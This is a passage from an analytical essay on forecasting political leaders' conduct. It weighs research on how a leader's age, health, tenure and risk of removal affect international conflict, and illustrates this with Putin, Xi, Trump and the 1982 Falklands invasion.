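The estimates for Putin and Xi use American death rates. These are probably tolerable for Xi, because the United Nations' *Life expectancy at specified ages for each sex* puts life expectancy at birth at 75.4 years for Chinese men and 75.8 for American men, though it has no Chinese figures for older ages. Russian men die much younger than Americans, and the BEARR Trust's *Rosstat refuses to release data on life expectancy in Russia* reports that Russia's statistics agency suspended publication of life expectancy by sex for 2024. If Putin's death rate were 50 per cent higher than that of American men his age, his chance of dying would be 17 per cent before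 May 2030 and 51 per cent before May 2036. That assumption is pessimistic, given a president's medical care.

These estimates are a starting point, based only on each man's age, sex and status. A reliable diagnosis would override them.

Trump has about two years left in power but can expect to live for another eight to twelve. The end dates of Putin's and Xi's current terms are weak evidence of when they will leave office, which depends on their health and on whether somebody removes them.

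If the two risks are independent, the chances of avoiding each can be multiplied. Suppose that Putin's risk of losing office other than by death is 3 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. His chance of avoiding removal until May 2036 would be about 75 per cent and his chance of living that long, using the politicians' ratio, about 77 per cent, so his chance of still being in power would be a little under 60 per cent. Using the base rates for changes of leader given earlier would count death twice, because they already include leaders who died.

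The risks are probably not fully independent. A sick ruler may lose his supporters before he dies, because he can no longer promise them future rewards and they need a place with his successor. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018) examines how health affects regular and irregular removal from office, and notes that there had been few systematic studies. Until there is better evidence, the product of the two chances is best treated as an upper limit for a leader known to be ill.

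### How others treat an old leader

A leader's age also affects how other people act, which sometimes makes his position safer. Magni Berton and Panel argue that opponents of a dictator can either rebel or wait for him to go, and waiting is less of a burden when he is old. They point to the Vatican, where nobody can vote a pope out and the cardinals have chosen men averaging 64 years old since 1503. US presidents, whom voters can remove, have averaged 55 when elected.

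The test of this argument used 171 outbreaks of internal conflict in which at least 25 people died in battle. It excluded separatist wars because a new ruler in the capital might not settle them. In weakly institutionalized autocracies, each additional year of a leader's age was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of civil war. In a second analysis covering all regimes, the figure was about 3 per cent. Ten years of ageing would therefore reduce the odds by between a quarter and two fifths. The estimates control for how long the leader had already ruled, so they do not merely reflect that old dictators have often had decades to crush their enemies.

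Age made no clear difference in democracies, military regimes or single-party states, which have other ways of replacing a leader. In monarchies the risk seemed to rise with age, perhaps because relatives fight over the succession, but that result rests on only six outbreaks. By these categories, Xi's age should have little effect on the risk of civil war in China. Russia holds multiparty elections that the incumbent does not lose, which puts it closer to the weakly institutionalized group, where opponents of an ageing ruler have a reason to wait rather than rebel. The pattern fits the theory, though nobody has shown directly that would-be rebels took a dictator's age into account.

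Opponents who wait for an autocrat to die may be disappointed. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. A natural death is usually one of the calmer ways for a dictatorship to change hands. Magni Berton and Panel did find that the odds of civil war in weakly institutionalized autocracies were about five times as high in years when the leader changed, but those changes include coups and revolts, and a war may itself have brought the leader down. Autocrats who die in office are also a select group, since they had avoided being overthrown until then.

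Foreign governments have to guess at an old leader's condition and can get it wrong. Byun and Carson (2023), in *More than a Number*, used declassified documents to trace how American officials judged Syngman Rhee of South Korea and Mao Tse-tung and Chou En-lai of China. They argue that impressions from personal meetings mattered more than the leaders' actual ages. When a leader seemed senile, officials fell back on stereotypes about old people and judged him harshly, while a leader they had long dismissed could surprise them by being alert and fit. These impressions influenced whether Washington tried to work with the leader or around him.

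An analyst can take reports of a leader's poor health into account without relying on them. For example, a diplomat might say that a ruler of 74 looked frail. In the life table, the yearly risk of death at that age is about 3 per cent. If there is a one-in-five chance that he has an illness that would raise the risk to 30 per cent, his overall risk is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 8.4 per cent. That is nearly three times the ordinary risk, but he would still have about a 92 per cent chance of surviving the year.

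## Weighing a leader's age

Ritchie (2026), in *One in ten people are older than 65*, calculated that three in four people live in a country whose leader is over 65, and two in three live in one whose leader is over 70. In October 2026, nine of the G20's 19 national leaders were 70 or older, and three were under 50. Even a small effect of age on leaders' willingness to gamble would therefore matter in much of the world.

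Political scientists disagree about whether older leaders are more or less prone to conflict. Those who compare leaders across the whole historical record usually find that older ones get into more militarized disputes. But researchers who look only at close elections between an older and a younger candidate find much less conflict where the older one won.

### The case that older leaders fight more

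*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, states with older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. The risk rose most steeply with age in intermediate regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. In personalist regimes, where one person controls the main decisions, the risk of conflict instead fell with age relative to other regimes.

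They explained the general pattern by time horizons, in line with the common belief about old leaders. They suggest that older leaders "attempt to build their legacies faster" and so may have to accept riskier choices, in a passage quoted by Calin and Prins (2015) in *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making*.

In 2010, Daehee Bak and Glenn Palmer examined a remark by Joe Biden, then a candidate for vice president, that foreign enemies would test a young and inexperienced leader. According to Calin and Prins, they found instead that a 70-year-old leader was 26 per cent more likely than a 40-year-old to be the target of a dispute. A 40-year-old's risk of being targeted was 41 per cent higher after six years in office than after a month, while a 75-year-old's was 6 per cent lower.

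Being targeted by another government is weak evidence that an old leader is reckless, because the other government made the first move. Rivals may target him because they expect concessions, or he may have provoked them. Their view of him may also depend little on his age, since Byun and Carson found that impressions from personal meetings mattered more.

Calin and Prins repeated the test for the United States from 1918 to 2001. They took each pairing of the United States with another country in each year, and recorded whether a dispute broke out. There were 179 disputes in 9,815 observations, or about 1.8 per cent. Their version of Bak and Palmer's model estimates the logarithm of the odds of a dispute as

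0.065 × age + 0.466 × years in office − 0.008 × age × years in office + other terms

where the other terms cover such things as distance, alliances and relative power. On inauguration day, a president ten years older than another has odds of a dispute e^0.65, or about 1.9, times as high. After four years in office the ratio is down to about 1.4, and after eight it is about 1, meaning no difference. Calin and Prins conclude that age matters only in roughly the first five years.

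In the same equation, time in office has opposite effects on younger and older presidents. An extra year adds 0.466 − 0.008 × age, which is positive below about 58 and negative above it. Calin and Prins say that longer-serving presidents are more prone to disputes, whereas Potter's *Does Experience Matter?* (2007) found that the United States became less likely to enter an international crisis as an administration gained time in office. The equation helps reconcile these claims, because Calin and Prins's own figures agree with Potter's finding for presidents over about 58.

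Researchers also disagree partly because they counted different things. In *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises*, an earlier version of the same work, Potter (2007) attributes the contrast with global studies to their counting militarized disputes rather than crises. Crises have to meet stricter criteria, so a leader could have many disputes and few crises.

The American evidence is limited because its 9,815 observations cover only 16 presidents. In any year, the president's age is the same in every pairing of the United States with another country, so adding countries adds no information about how older and younger presidents differ. Ronald Reagan and Dwight Eisenhower, who left office at 77 and 70, account for 59 of the 179 disputes. Bill Clinton, who took office at 46, had 23. When Calin and Prins used a second statistical method, the coefficient on age fell from 0.065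 to 0.034, with a standard error of 0.023, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

Calin and Prins think that experience of executive office is a better guide than age. In their main model, presidents who had been governors, cabinet members or vice presidents were 58 per cent less likely to have a dispute. But only Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy lacked such experience, and they served one after the other from 1953 to 1963, so the estimate could easily reflect a tense decade of the Cold War.

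### How worried voters could create the pattern

Older leaders could have more disputes even if age had no effect on their behaviour. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023), in *Leader age and international conflict*, point out that voters may favour an older candidate when they expect a conflict. The danger would then explain both the leader's age and the disputes. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Spisak (2012), in *The General Age of Leadership*, found that people preferred leaders with older faces when their group was in conflict with another.

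A small preference of this kind would be enough. Suppose that half of all elections take place in quiet times, when the chance of a dispute in the following year is 5 per cent, and half in tense times, when it is 20 per cent. Age makes no difference to what leaders do. Voters choose the older candidate in 40 per cent of the quiet elections and 60 per cent of the tense ones. The dispute rate under older leaders is then

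0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

and under younger leaders it is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

Older leaders would appear 27 per cent more prone to disputes, about the same difference that Bak and Palmer found between leaders aged 70 and 40. This doesn't prove that voters' fears produced Bak and Palmer's result. Researchers control for factors such as military power and alliances, which capture some of the danger, but what voters expected on election day is harder to measure.

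A correlation between leader age and danger that comes from voters' fears is useful mainly to an assessor who doesn't already know whether times are tense. Someone told only that a country has an old leader would be right to raise the estimate from 12.5 to 14 per cent, because the leader's age is a clue that times are tense. But an assessor who already knows this from the news should estimate 20 per cent whatever the leader's age, since adding something for age would count the danger twice. Most people who assess a particular leader already know whether times are tense, so the correlation is of little use to them.

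### Close elections between old and young candidates

Bertoli and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a close-election design, also called regression discontinuity. Borgschulte and Vogler used the same method to study politicians' lifespans. In 1976, for example, Jimmy Carter, who was 52, beat Gerald Ford, who was 63, by about two percentage points. If the campaign had gone slightly differently, Ford could have won, and he would have had the same army and faced the same Soviet Union. Across enough such elections, countries where the older candidate barely won should have faced similar dangers, on average, to countries where the younger one barely won.

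This comparison would give the right answer in the invented example above, because if chance picked the winner in both quiet and tense times, older and younger leaders would govern the same mix of countries and have the same dispute rate of 12.5 per cent.

Bertoli and colleagues studied close national elections between candidates at least ten years apart in age and found that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate won. Silverman, Acosta and Huang (2023), in *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars*, describe an earlier version of the study as showing that younger leaders tended to start more disputes. The difference therefore seems unlikely to come only from rivals leaving older leaders alone.

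The mix of regimes can't explain why this result differs from the 2005 one, because Horowitz and colleagues found that the risk of starting a dispute rose with age in democracies too, although less than in intermediate regimes. If both sets of calculations are sound, the most likely explanation is that older leaders tend to govern in more dangerous circumstances. The results may also differ because the studies measure age differently. The close-election study compares each winner's age with the opponent's, so a 50-year-old winner counts as old against a rival of 38 and as young against a rival of 65.

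### What a narrow victory can tell an assessor

The political scientist John Marshall published the main criticism of this kind of study in 2024. He argued that chance may decide who wins a close election, but it does not determine the candidates' characteristics. An older candidate may also be richer, more conservative, more experienced or more likely to have served in the army, so comparing older and younger winners does not separate the effect of age from the effects of these other differences.

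Close races can make the problem worse. In Marshall's example, if some voters are biased against women, a woman who ties with a man is probably the more competent of the two, because she needed some extra strength to overcome the bias. Similarly, if voters worry that a man of 72 is too old for the job, he will tie with a rival of 50 only if he has some compensating strength, such as a reputation for staying calm. His calmness might then keep the country out of a war, and a careless reader of the study would attribute the peace to his age.

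Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, accept much of this but say that Marshall is asking the method the wrong question. They separate two effects:

- the effect of electing the older candidate, which is the difference between what happens to a country if the older candidate wins and what happens to the same country if the younger one wins
- the effect of being older, which is the difference between what a given leader does and what the same leader would do at a younger age

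Comparing close elections measures the effect of electing the older candidate, averaged over countries where the vote was nearly tied, but not the effect of age itself. Bertoli and Hazlett illustrate the difference with a diagram in which electing a college graduate has about five times the effect of the education itself. Of 28 recent articles using this design in three leading journals, 17 were inconsistent about which effect they had measured.

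Bertoli and Hazlett also argue that the effect of electing someone is usually the one people want to know. This is a good answer for a voter or a party choosing between two candidates, who will get the whole person and not just the age. It helps less with a leader who is already in office. A study that compares 65-year-old winners with 50-year-old winners can't say whether a president will become more cautious between 78 and 82. (Bertoli is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent defence of the study on age.)

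Incumbency is probably the most troublesome of the bundled differences, because the older candidate may often be the one already in power. If he wins, the country keeps a leader its rivals know instead of getting a newcomer. Potter's finding that American crises become rarer as an administration gains time in office suggests that continuity alone could reduce conflict. Researchers can check whether incumbents were equally common among older candidates who barely won and those who barely lost, a kind of test that Bertoli and Hazlett recommend. Passing it would support the comparison between countries, but would not separate the effect of age from that of keeping an experienced leader.

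Another limit is that close races between candidates far apart in age are rare. Crooked Timber's *The (Electoral) Politics of Age Gaps* (2024) lists American presidential candidates since 1992 by year of birth. In four of the eight elections up to 2020, the candidates were within four years of each other in age, and the races were close. In the other four, they were between 14 and 25 years apart, and the younger candidate won comfortably in the Electoral College each time. Donald Trump's narrow victory in 2024 over Kamala Harris, who is 18 years younger, broke the pattern. When candidates far apart in age finish nearly level in votes, both the candidates and the race may therefore be unusual.

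Bertoli and colleagues reply that their sample is fairly representative of democracies, so the result should hold in other democracies. Their result can't settle anything about dictators, who don't submit to elections they might narrowly lose. The best evidence on dictators is still the 2005 comparison, despite its confounding problems.

That comparison has another weakness for personalist regimes. Reckless dictators may lose wars and fall from power before they grow old, leaving mostly careful ones in the older age groups. Risk-taking would then decline with age even if no individual dictator became calmer. Old dictators may also have less trouble at home. Magni Berton and Panel found fewer civil wars under older rulers in weakly institutionalized autocracies, and a ruler who fears no revolt has less reason to distract the public with a conflict abroad. Nobody has tested whether this explains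 the reversal.

### Short horizon or calmer temperament

Age could affect a leader's decisions by shortening their time horizon or by changing their temperament. A shorter horizon can make a leader more or less aggressive, depending on when the gains and losses arrive, whereas a calmer temperament should make a leader less aggressive whatever the timing.

The most useful evidence comes from Silverman and colleagues, although they studied rebel leaders and not heads of state. Their study covers 425 leaders of organizations that fought in civil wars between 1980 and 2011. In most years the war continued. The table shows how often it ended in each of three ways in a given year.

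| Outcome in a given year | Leader 35 or under | Leader 36 to 64 | Leader 65 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peace agreement | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Government victory | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Rebel victory | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Young leaders were the most likely to lose, and old leaders were the most likely to settle. Middle-aged leaders won slightly more often than young ones and clearly more often than old ones. These differences grew when Silverman and colleagues controlled for the group's strength, foreign sponsors and similar factors. The estimated chance of an agreement rose above 20 per cent a year for the oldest leaders, compared with about 5 per cent for younger ones. The pattern also held when they controlled for the length of the war and the leader's years in command, so it is not just a result of older leaders being in longer-running wars.

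Silverman and colleagues attribute the old rebel leaders' settlements partly to short time horizons and concern for their legacies. Horowitz and colleagues used the same two motives to explain why old heads of state start disputes. Both explanations could be right. A rebel usually faces a stronger army, and victory may take decades. An old rebel may not live to see it, while an agreement gives him something now. A president who threatens a weaker neighbour may get a result within weeks, and he might never see the long-term harm. Predicting a war from a leader's age and concern for his legacy therefore first requires estimating how soon the war would benefit him.

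Temperament seems to explain the failures of the young better than a short time horizon does. A rebel of 25 expects to live for decades, so he is unlikely to have a short horizon unless he expects to die in the fighting. George Washington was 22 when he attacked a small French diplomatic party without provocation, then dug in with a few hundred men to await the reprisal and lost. In his forties, commanding the rebel army against Britain, he avoided unfavourable battles for much of the war. Silverman and colleagues cite research finding that older people control their emotions better, and that testosterone in men peaks in the mid-twenties and then falls by about 1 per cent a year. They also describe an experiment in which people read about and discussed three social disputes. Elderly people were better than middle-aged ones at seeing other points of view and finding compromises.

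This may apply only partly to people who run countries. A fall of 1 per cent a year amounts to only about 18 per cent between the ages of 50 and 70. The people in the experiment had no army and no office to lose, and politicians who reach the top at 70 may be more combative than most people of their age. Among the rebel leaders, the estimated chance of using terrorism in a given year fell from 60 per cent for the youngest towards 40 per cent for the middle-aged, and was similar for the old and the middle-aged. If using terrorism is a fair measure of aggression, most of the decline in aggression happens before the age at which people usually become head of government.

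Sudden changes in a leader's prospects offer a rough way to separate the two explanations, because they shorten the leader's time horizon without making the leader much older. King Hussein of Jordan learned in 1992, in his fifties, that he had cancer. He later said he knew he had to do all he could for peace in the time he had left, and he signed a treaty with Israel in 1994. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, survived a plane crash in the Libyan desert in April 1992 and signed the first Oslo agreement the next year, at 64. Some of his associates said the crash had made him readier to compromise. But he had also lost Soviet support and isolated himself by siding with Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War, which gave him reasons to settle at any age.

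Two chosen cases can't show what usually happens, but they suggest that leaders who see their time running out may hurry towards the legacy they most want. This need not be the safe option. Silverman and colleagues quote two scholars of leadership who say that Arafat took a "terminal risk for peace".

In most democracies, a typical contest might be between candidates aged 62 and 48, who can both expect to outlive their time in office. Temperament, experience or incumbency therefore more plausibly explains the close-election result than a short life horizon does. The horizon should matter more when comparing leaders of 60 and 80, where there is the least evidence.

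### How much to adjust for age

An assessor should start with the country's situation and the leader's own record, then adjust only slightly for age. The table gives rough multipliers for the odds that a leader over 70 will take a military gamble, compared with a leader in their fifties in the same position. These multipliers are judgements based on the balance of the evidence and are not taken directly from any study.

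| Regime | Main evidence on older leaders | Multiply the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy | Much less conflict after close elections, but more disputes in broad comparisons | 0.8 |
| Intermediate regime | Steepest rise in disputes with age, possibly because of confounding | 1.0 |
| Personalist regime | Risk falls with age relative to other regimes, possibly because the reckless fall early | 0.9 |
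| Single-party or military regime | No clear evidence | 1.0 |

If the estimate for a democracy was 10 per cent before considering age, a multiplier of 0.8 reduces it to 8 per cent. The close-election result alone would justify a larger reduction, but it includes the effects of experience, incumbency and political views, which an assessor can usually observe directly. It also mostly concerns leaders who were older than their opponents but not necessarily old. A reasonable analyst could choose any multiplier from about 0.65 to 1.0. The evidence does not justify treating an elected leader as more dangerous simply because he is old.

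The multiplier of 1.0 for an intermediate regime is meant for an assessor who already knows how tense the country's relations are. An assessor who knows almost nothing else about the country could use 1.1 or 1.2, because an old leader may be a sign of danger.

All of this evidence concerns the use of force. For other gambles, such as a weapons programme or a race to build advanced AI, a cautious assessor might apply half the correction, so that 0.8 becomes 0.9. The correction should also be smaller if the assessor has already allowed for the leader's short life horizon when valuing the gains and losses, since the measured effect of age may partly reflect that horizon.

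Other facts about a leader's past can be more informative than age. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) examine age alongside other background traits in *The Experiences That Matter I*, a chapter of *Why Leaders Fight*. They report that leaders who served in the military but never saw combat are among the most prone to conflict. Former rebels also stand out, while education shows no relationship to conflict. These findings are averages too. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge on the Cambridge Blog that Carter served on submarines and never saw combat, yet few people thought him an aggressive president.

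The table changes little for the three leaders whose prospects of survival appear above. Putin's Russia is closest to the personalist category, which suggests a multiplier of 0.9, but he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine at 69, and that decision is much better evidence about him than the average for old dictators. Xi leads a single-party state in which he holds unusual personal power, so his multiplier lies between 0.9 and 1.0. Trump's would be 0.8, but his own decisions about the use of force over nearly six years as president deserve far more weight than his age.

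## Judging what fear of losing power does

A leader ages slowly, but his hold on power can weaken within weeks. The familiar prediction is that he will then start a conflict abroad. Political scientists who study these diversionary wars give three reasons why one might help him. He can blame a foreign enemy for his own failures. People who feel threatened by outsiders may put aside their quarrels with the government, which researchers call rallying around the flag. And if he is about to fall anyway, he may gamble for resurrection, which means risking a war in the hope that winning it will keep him in power.

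Researchers tested the prediction for decades without agreeing on an answer, partly because the theory is about leaders, while most tests compared countries. The United States had two presidents in 1953, for example, and a record kept by country doesn't show which of them started that year's crisis with Guatemala. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans gave Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower separate entries and assigned the crisis to Eisenhower, who had just been elected.

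They did the same for 1,505 leaders in 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Contrary to the prediction, leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start an international crisis as leaders with a high risk. The table gives the estimated chance that a typical leader would start one in a given year. Mixed regimes lie between democracy and autocracy, and countries in turmoil have no settled regime, often because they are in transition.

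| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Country in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Democratic leaders may start fewer crises mainly because they are more likely to lose office. A democratic leader had about a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a crisis in a given year, half the figure for an autocrat. Democratic leaders at peace had a 17 per cent yearly chance of losing office, compared with 7 per cent for autocrats. Among leaders who faced the same risk of losing office, Chiozza and Goemans found no clear difference between democrats and autocrats in how often they started crises.

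### Separating cause from effect

Insecurity may affect whether a leader starts a crisis, but the crisis also affects how secure he is. If a leader attacks a neighbour, loses and falls within the year, the record for that year shows a crisis and a fallen leader. This does not establish that he fought because he was insecure, since he may have been safe until he lost. Victories distort the record in the other direction, by making leaders who fight look secure.

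Chiozza and Goemans deal with this in two stages. They first estimate each leader's risk of losing office and readiness to start a crisis from facts about the leader and the country. They then estimate how each affects the other, using the first-stage estimates in place of what actually happened:

crisis score = −0.330 × estimated removal score + other terms

removal score = 0.747 × estimated crisis score + other terms

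The normal distribution turns each score into a probability. A score of −2 means a chance of about 2 per cent, and a score of −1 about 16 per cent. The main result is that leaders at greater risk of removal start fewer crises, as the minus sign in the first equation shows.

The method works only if some facts directly affect one score but not the other. Chiozza and Goemans assume that the usual length of tenure in a country directly affects how secure its leader is but not how willing he is to fight. If a leader in a country where leaders usually last two years starts fewer crises than a similar leader in a country where they usually last ten, his insecurity is the more likely cause, because this year's crises can't explain why his country has always changed leaders so often. They make the same assumption about the leader's age and the outcomes of conflicts. They also assume that the number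 of borders, major-power status and the time since the last crisis directly affect a leader's willingness to fight but not his security.

The second equation counts against the idea that people rally around a threatened leader. Among leaders at peace, those whose circumstances made a crisis likely were 3.6 times as likely to lose office as those with a low risk of crisis in democracies, and 6.2 times as likely in autocracies. However, a democratic leader's yearly chance of losing office was lower after a victory (8.6 per cent) or a draw (9.2 per cent) than at peace (16.8 per cent). Even after a defeat it was 14.9 per cent, no worse than at peace.

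Those odds make starting a crisis look like a good bet for an insecure leader, yet few did it, probably because leaders are selective about which crises they start. The figures cover crises that a leader thought worth starting or could not avoid. A desperate leader with no promising target would face worse odds.

The results for the economy may explain why earlier studies found so little. Growth makes leaders more secure and therefore more willing to start a crisis, but it also directly reduces the chance of one. These effects roughly cancel out, so a researcher who used a recession as the sign of a leader in trouble could find no link with conflict even though the leader's insecurity mattered.

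### Rivals who keep their distance

An insecure leader might also start few crises because other governments avoid disputes with him. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, reason that a leader who would gain at home from a fight can hold out for better terms abroad, since war is less bad for him than for a secure leader. Rivals who confronted him would get less and be more likely to end up at war, so they should choose other targets.

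The data only partly support this. Leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to be the target of a crisis. But a greater risk of being targeted did not help a leader stay in office, so the data do not show the domestic benefit that is supposed to make him a dangerous opponent. Rivals may hold back for another reason, such as preferring to wait for a successor or doubting that a failing leader could deliver on an agreement.

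Weak leaders may have few conflicts partly because other governments are cautious about confronting them. An analyst who expects a weak prime minister to avoid conflict should check whether her rivals are still holding back. If one of them has already moved troops to the border, the average record of weak leaders matters less than how she would respond.

### Being voted out and being overthrown

*Peace through Insecurity* counted all removals together. In their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans used data from 1919 to 2003 to separate the risk of regular removal from the risk of forcible removal, and found that the two have opposite effects.

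When the risk of regular removal rises from 10 to 30 per cent, an average parliamentary leader's chance of starting a crisis falls from about 1.1 per cent to almost nothing. When the risk of forcible removal rises by the same amount, a mixed-regime leader's chance of starting one rises from about 8.1 to 13.6 per cent.

These numbers are calculated from the scores. An increase in the risk of removal from 10 to 30 per cent raises the removal score by about 0.76. Each additional point on the removal score is estimated to lower the crisis score by roughly 2.1 for regular removal and raise it by roughly 0.4 for forcible removal. The parliamentary leader's crisis score therefore falls by about 1.6, from −2.3 to −3.9, which corresponds to a chance of less than 0.01 per cent. The other leader's crisis score rises by 0.3, from −1.4 to −1.1.

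The first result is too extreme to take literally, though its direction deserves more trust than its size. In June 1981 Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, ordered an airstrike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before an election. His party came first by about 10,000 votes, according to *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025). In a race that close, Begin's risk of regular removal was far more than 30 per cent, and under the model there would have been almost no chance of an attack.

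Conflict also seems to affect the two kinds of removal differently. In the 2011 estimates, a greater readiness to start conflicts is associated with a lower risk of regular removal but a higher risk of forcible removal. But winning or drawing a crisis is associated with a clearly lower risk of forcible removal. A leader who fears a coup thus takes on extra danger by starting a crisis, but can reduce that danger if the crisis ends well. One would expect this pattern if some of these leaders were gambling.

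### What happens to leaders who fall

The risk of forcible removal probably affects leaders differently from the risk of peaceful removal, because forcible removal is far more likely to end in exile, prison or death. A prime minister who expects to lose an election still has a safe retirement to protect, while a dictator who expects a coup does not.

Goemans first used this reasoning to explain how wars end. In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War, he asked why some losing governments refused to settle. A highly repressive dictator can often survive a modest defeat by crushing any protest, while an elected leader will probably lose office but can expect to retire in peace. The rulers of imperial Germany and Russia were in a worse position than either, because they could not fully suppress their opponents and had given them reasons for revenge.

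For such rulers a modest defeat could be as dangerous as a disastrous one, so they had little to lose personally by fighting on. Goemans argued that this is why German leaders raised their war aims when their prospects got worse. A modest settlement would have left them without enough gains to buy off the people who might overthrow them. Their subjects would have been much better off with a modest defeat than with two more years of war and a worse defeat.

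Debs and Goemans extend the argument to bargaining before a war. Suppose a leader can avoid a war by giving up a disputed province. Keeping office is worth 1 to him, and the other harms of fighting amount to 0.3 on the same scale. Giving up the province would make him 20 percentage points more likely to lose office than fighting would.

- If he could retire safely, the concession costs him 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so he gives up the province.
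- If he would go to prison, which he rates at −1, losing office costs him 2 instead of 1. The concession now costs 0.4, and he fights.
- If he would go to prison but the concession raised his chance of falling by only 10 points, it would cost 0.2, and he would again give up the province.

The example shows why a rival can't judge a leader's readiness to compromise from his insecurity alone. It also matters whether the settlement itself would bring him down. Debs and Goemans tested their model on countries' involvement in war and report that it predicts the differences among types of non-democratic regime. This supports the model, but dictatorships of different types also differ in their armies, their neighbours and how they choose leaders, which could also affect their involvement in war.

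### Argentina in 1982

The Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands looks at first like a case of a government gambling to save itself. General Galtieri faced no election, but his fellow officers could remove him, as they had removed his predecessor, Roberto Viola, in December 1981, and military rule itself might collapse. The armed forces had killed thousands of people since seizing power in 1976, so officers could expect trials under a civilian government. A successful invasion would also have helped the junta, because most Argentines regarded the islands as theirs.

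All of this suggested a gamble, but it would not have justified a confident forecast of one. The 2011 estimates are highest for mixed regimes, and even there a leader with a 30 per cent risk of forcible removal has only about a one-in-seven chance of starting a crisis in a given year. Most rulers who fear losing power do something else, such as arresting their rivals or raising army pay.

Fravel (2010) offers a good rival explanation in *The Limits of Diversion*, arguing that the junta acted mainly because it thought its position in the dispute was getting worse. Talks with Britain had stalled. In March 1982 a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island, raised the prospect that Britain would send reinforcements and make a later landing much harder. The junta also doubted that Britain would fight to recover the islands. If so, it expected a fairly easy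 success and misjudged Britain's response.

The Argentine navy began planning a landing in December 1981, more than three months before the large demonstration that came just before the Falklands invasion, so the demonstration can't have given the junta the idea. But the economy was already in crisis in December and the regime was already unpopular, so the junta could still have had a domestic motive. Most plausibly, its weakness at home made seizing the islands more attractive, while events on South Georgia determined when it acted.

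Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June, and Galtieri's fellow generals removed him within days. Elections followed in 1983, and in 1986 a military court sentenced him to prison for his conduct of the war.

### New leaders and established ones

A leader's risk of removal usually changes over his time in power, in different ways in democracies and autocracies. Valenzuela Correa and Smith attribute this to how leaders reward the people who keep them in office. An autocrat who depends on a few hundred people can give each of them a valuable private benefit, such as a monopoly or a ministry. An elected leader depends on millions and has to offer public benefits, which voters might get equally well from the next government.

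Private benefits buy loyalty only if supporters expect to keep receiving them. A new autocrat doesn't yet know whom he trusts, and he will replace some of his supporters as he finds out. Suppose he would trust only one person in ten, and each year he identifies half of those in his circle he would distrust and replaces them at random. A supporter has a 55 per cent chance of keeping his place in the first year. After ten years, the share of the circle he would distrust has fallen from 90 to about 54 per cent, and a supporter's chance of keeping his place has risen to about 73 per cent. After twenty years, that chance is 84 per cent. His supporters then have much more to lose if he falls, so they will stand by him even after a failed war.

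The theory predicts that autocrats will be cautious at first and more willing to start disputes later, while elected leaders stay cautious unless they are close to losing office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested this with data on militarized disputes involving 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New leaders of both kinds had similarly low chances of getting into a dispute. Over their tenure, the chance fell slightly for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats, most clearly for disputes that the leader's own side started.

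Two defeats illustrate the difference. Anthony Eden had been British prime minister for about 18 months at the time of the Suez Crisis in 1956, and he resigned after it. Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for over ten years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove his army out, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also fits the pattern, since he had been in power for more than twenty years and had no serious challenger.

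The theory also implies that an established autocrat should start more disputes but put less effort into each. He depends less on winning than a new leader does, and any money he spends on a war can't go to his supporters.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 finding about forcible removal. If fear of a coup makes rulers start crises, new dictators with untested inner circles should be among the most likely to start them, but in the dispute data they are relatively cautious. The two studies count different events, and disputes include many minor incidents that never become crises. Autocrats who last for twenty years may also have been bolder or more capable from the start. Bak (2020), whom Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite, offers a compromise in which autocrats fight most in the middle of their rule, after they have won the early power struggles and before their power declines.

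New leaders can face more danger from abroad even if they start fewer disputes themselves. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models rivals who don't know how willing a new leader is to use force. They have a reason to test him, and he has a reason to act tough, because a reputation for resolve will bring him better terms later. Each change of leader starts the process again. Building a reputation requires sacrifices now for later benefits, so it should be most valuable to a new leader who expects to stay in office.

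The evidence on whether rivals do this is divided. Gelpi and Grieco (2001) found that leaders became less likely to be the target of a militarized crisis as they gained time in office. Bak and Palmer's figures show the reverse for leaders aged about 40, whose risk of being targeted in a dispute rose with tenure. A recent change of leader is therefore a reason to watch how rivals behave, but is not enough on its own to expect a crisis.

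The leader's own views about force also matter more when his hold on office is secure. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ* compares leaders from 1919 to 2001 who favoured using force (hawks) with those who were reluctant to (doves). Hawks were more likely to start crises, but the gap narrowed as leaders became more likely to lose office. An analyst should therefore look closely at a secure leader's record and opinions, but for a leader who is about to fall, these are less informative than his political position.

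### How much the evidence can bear

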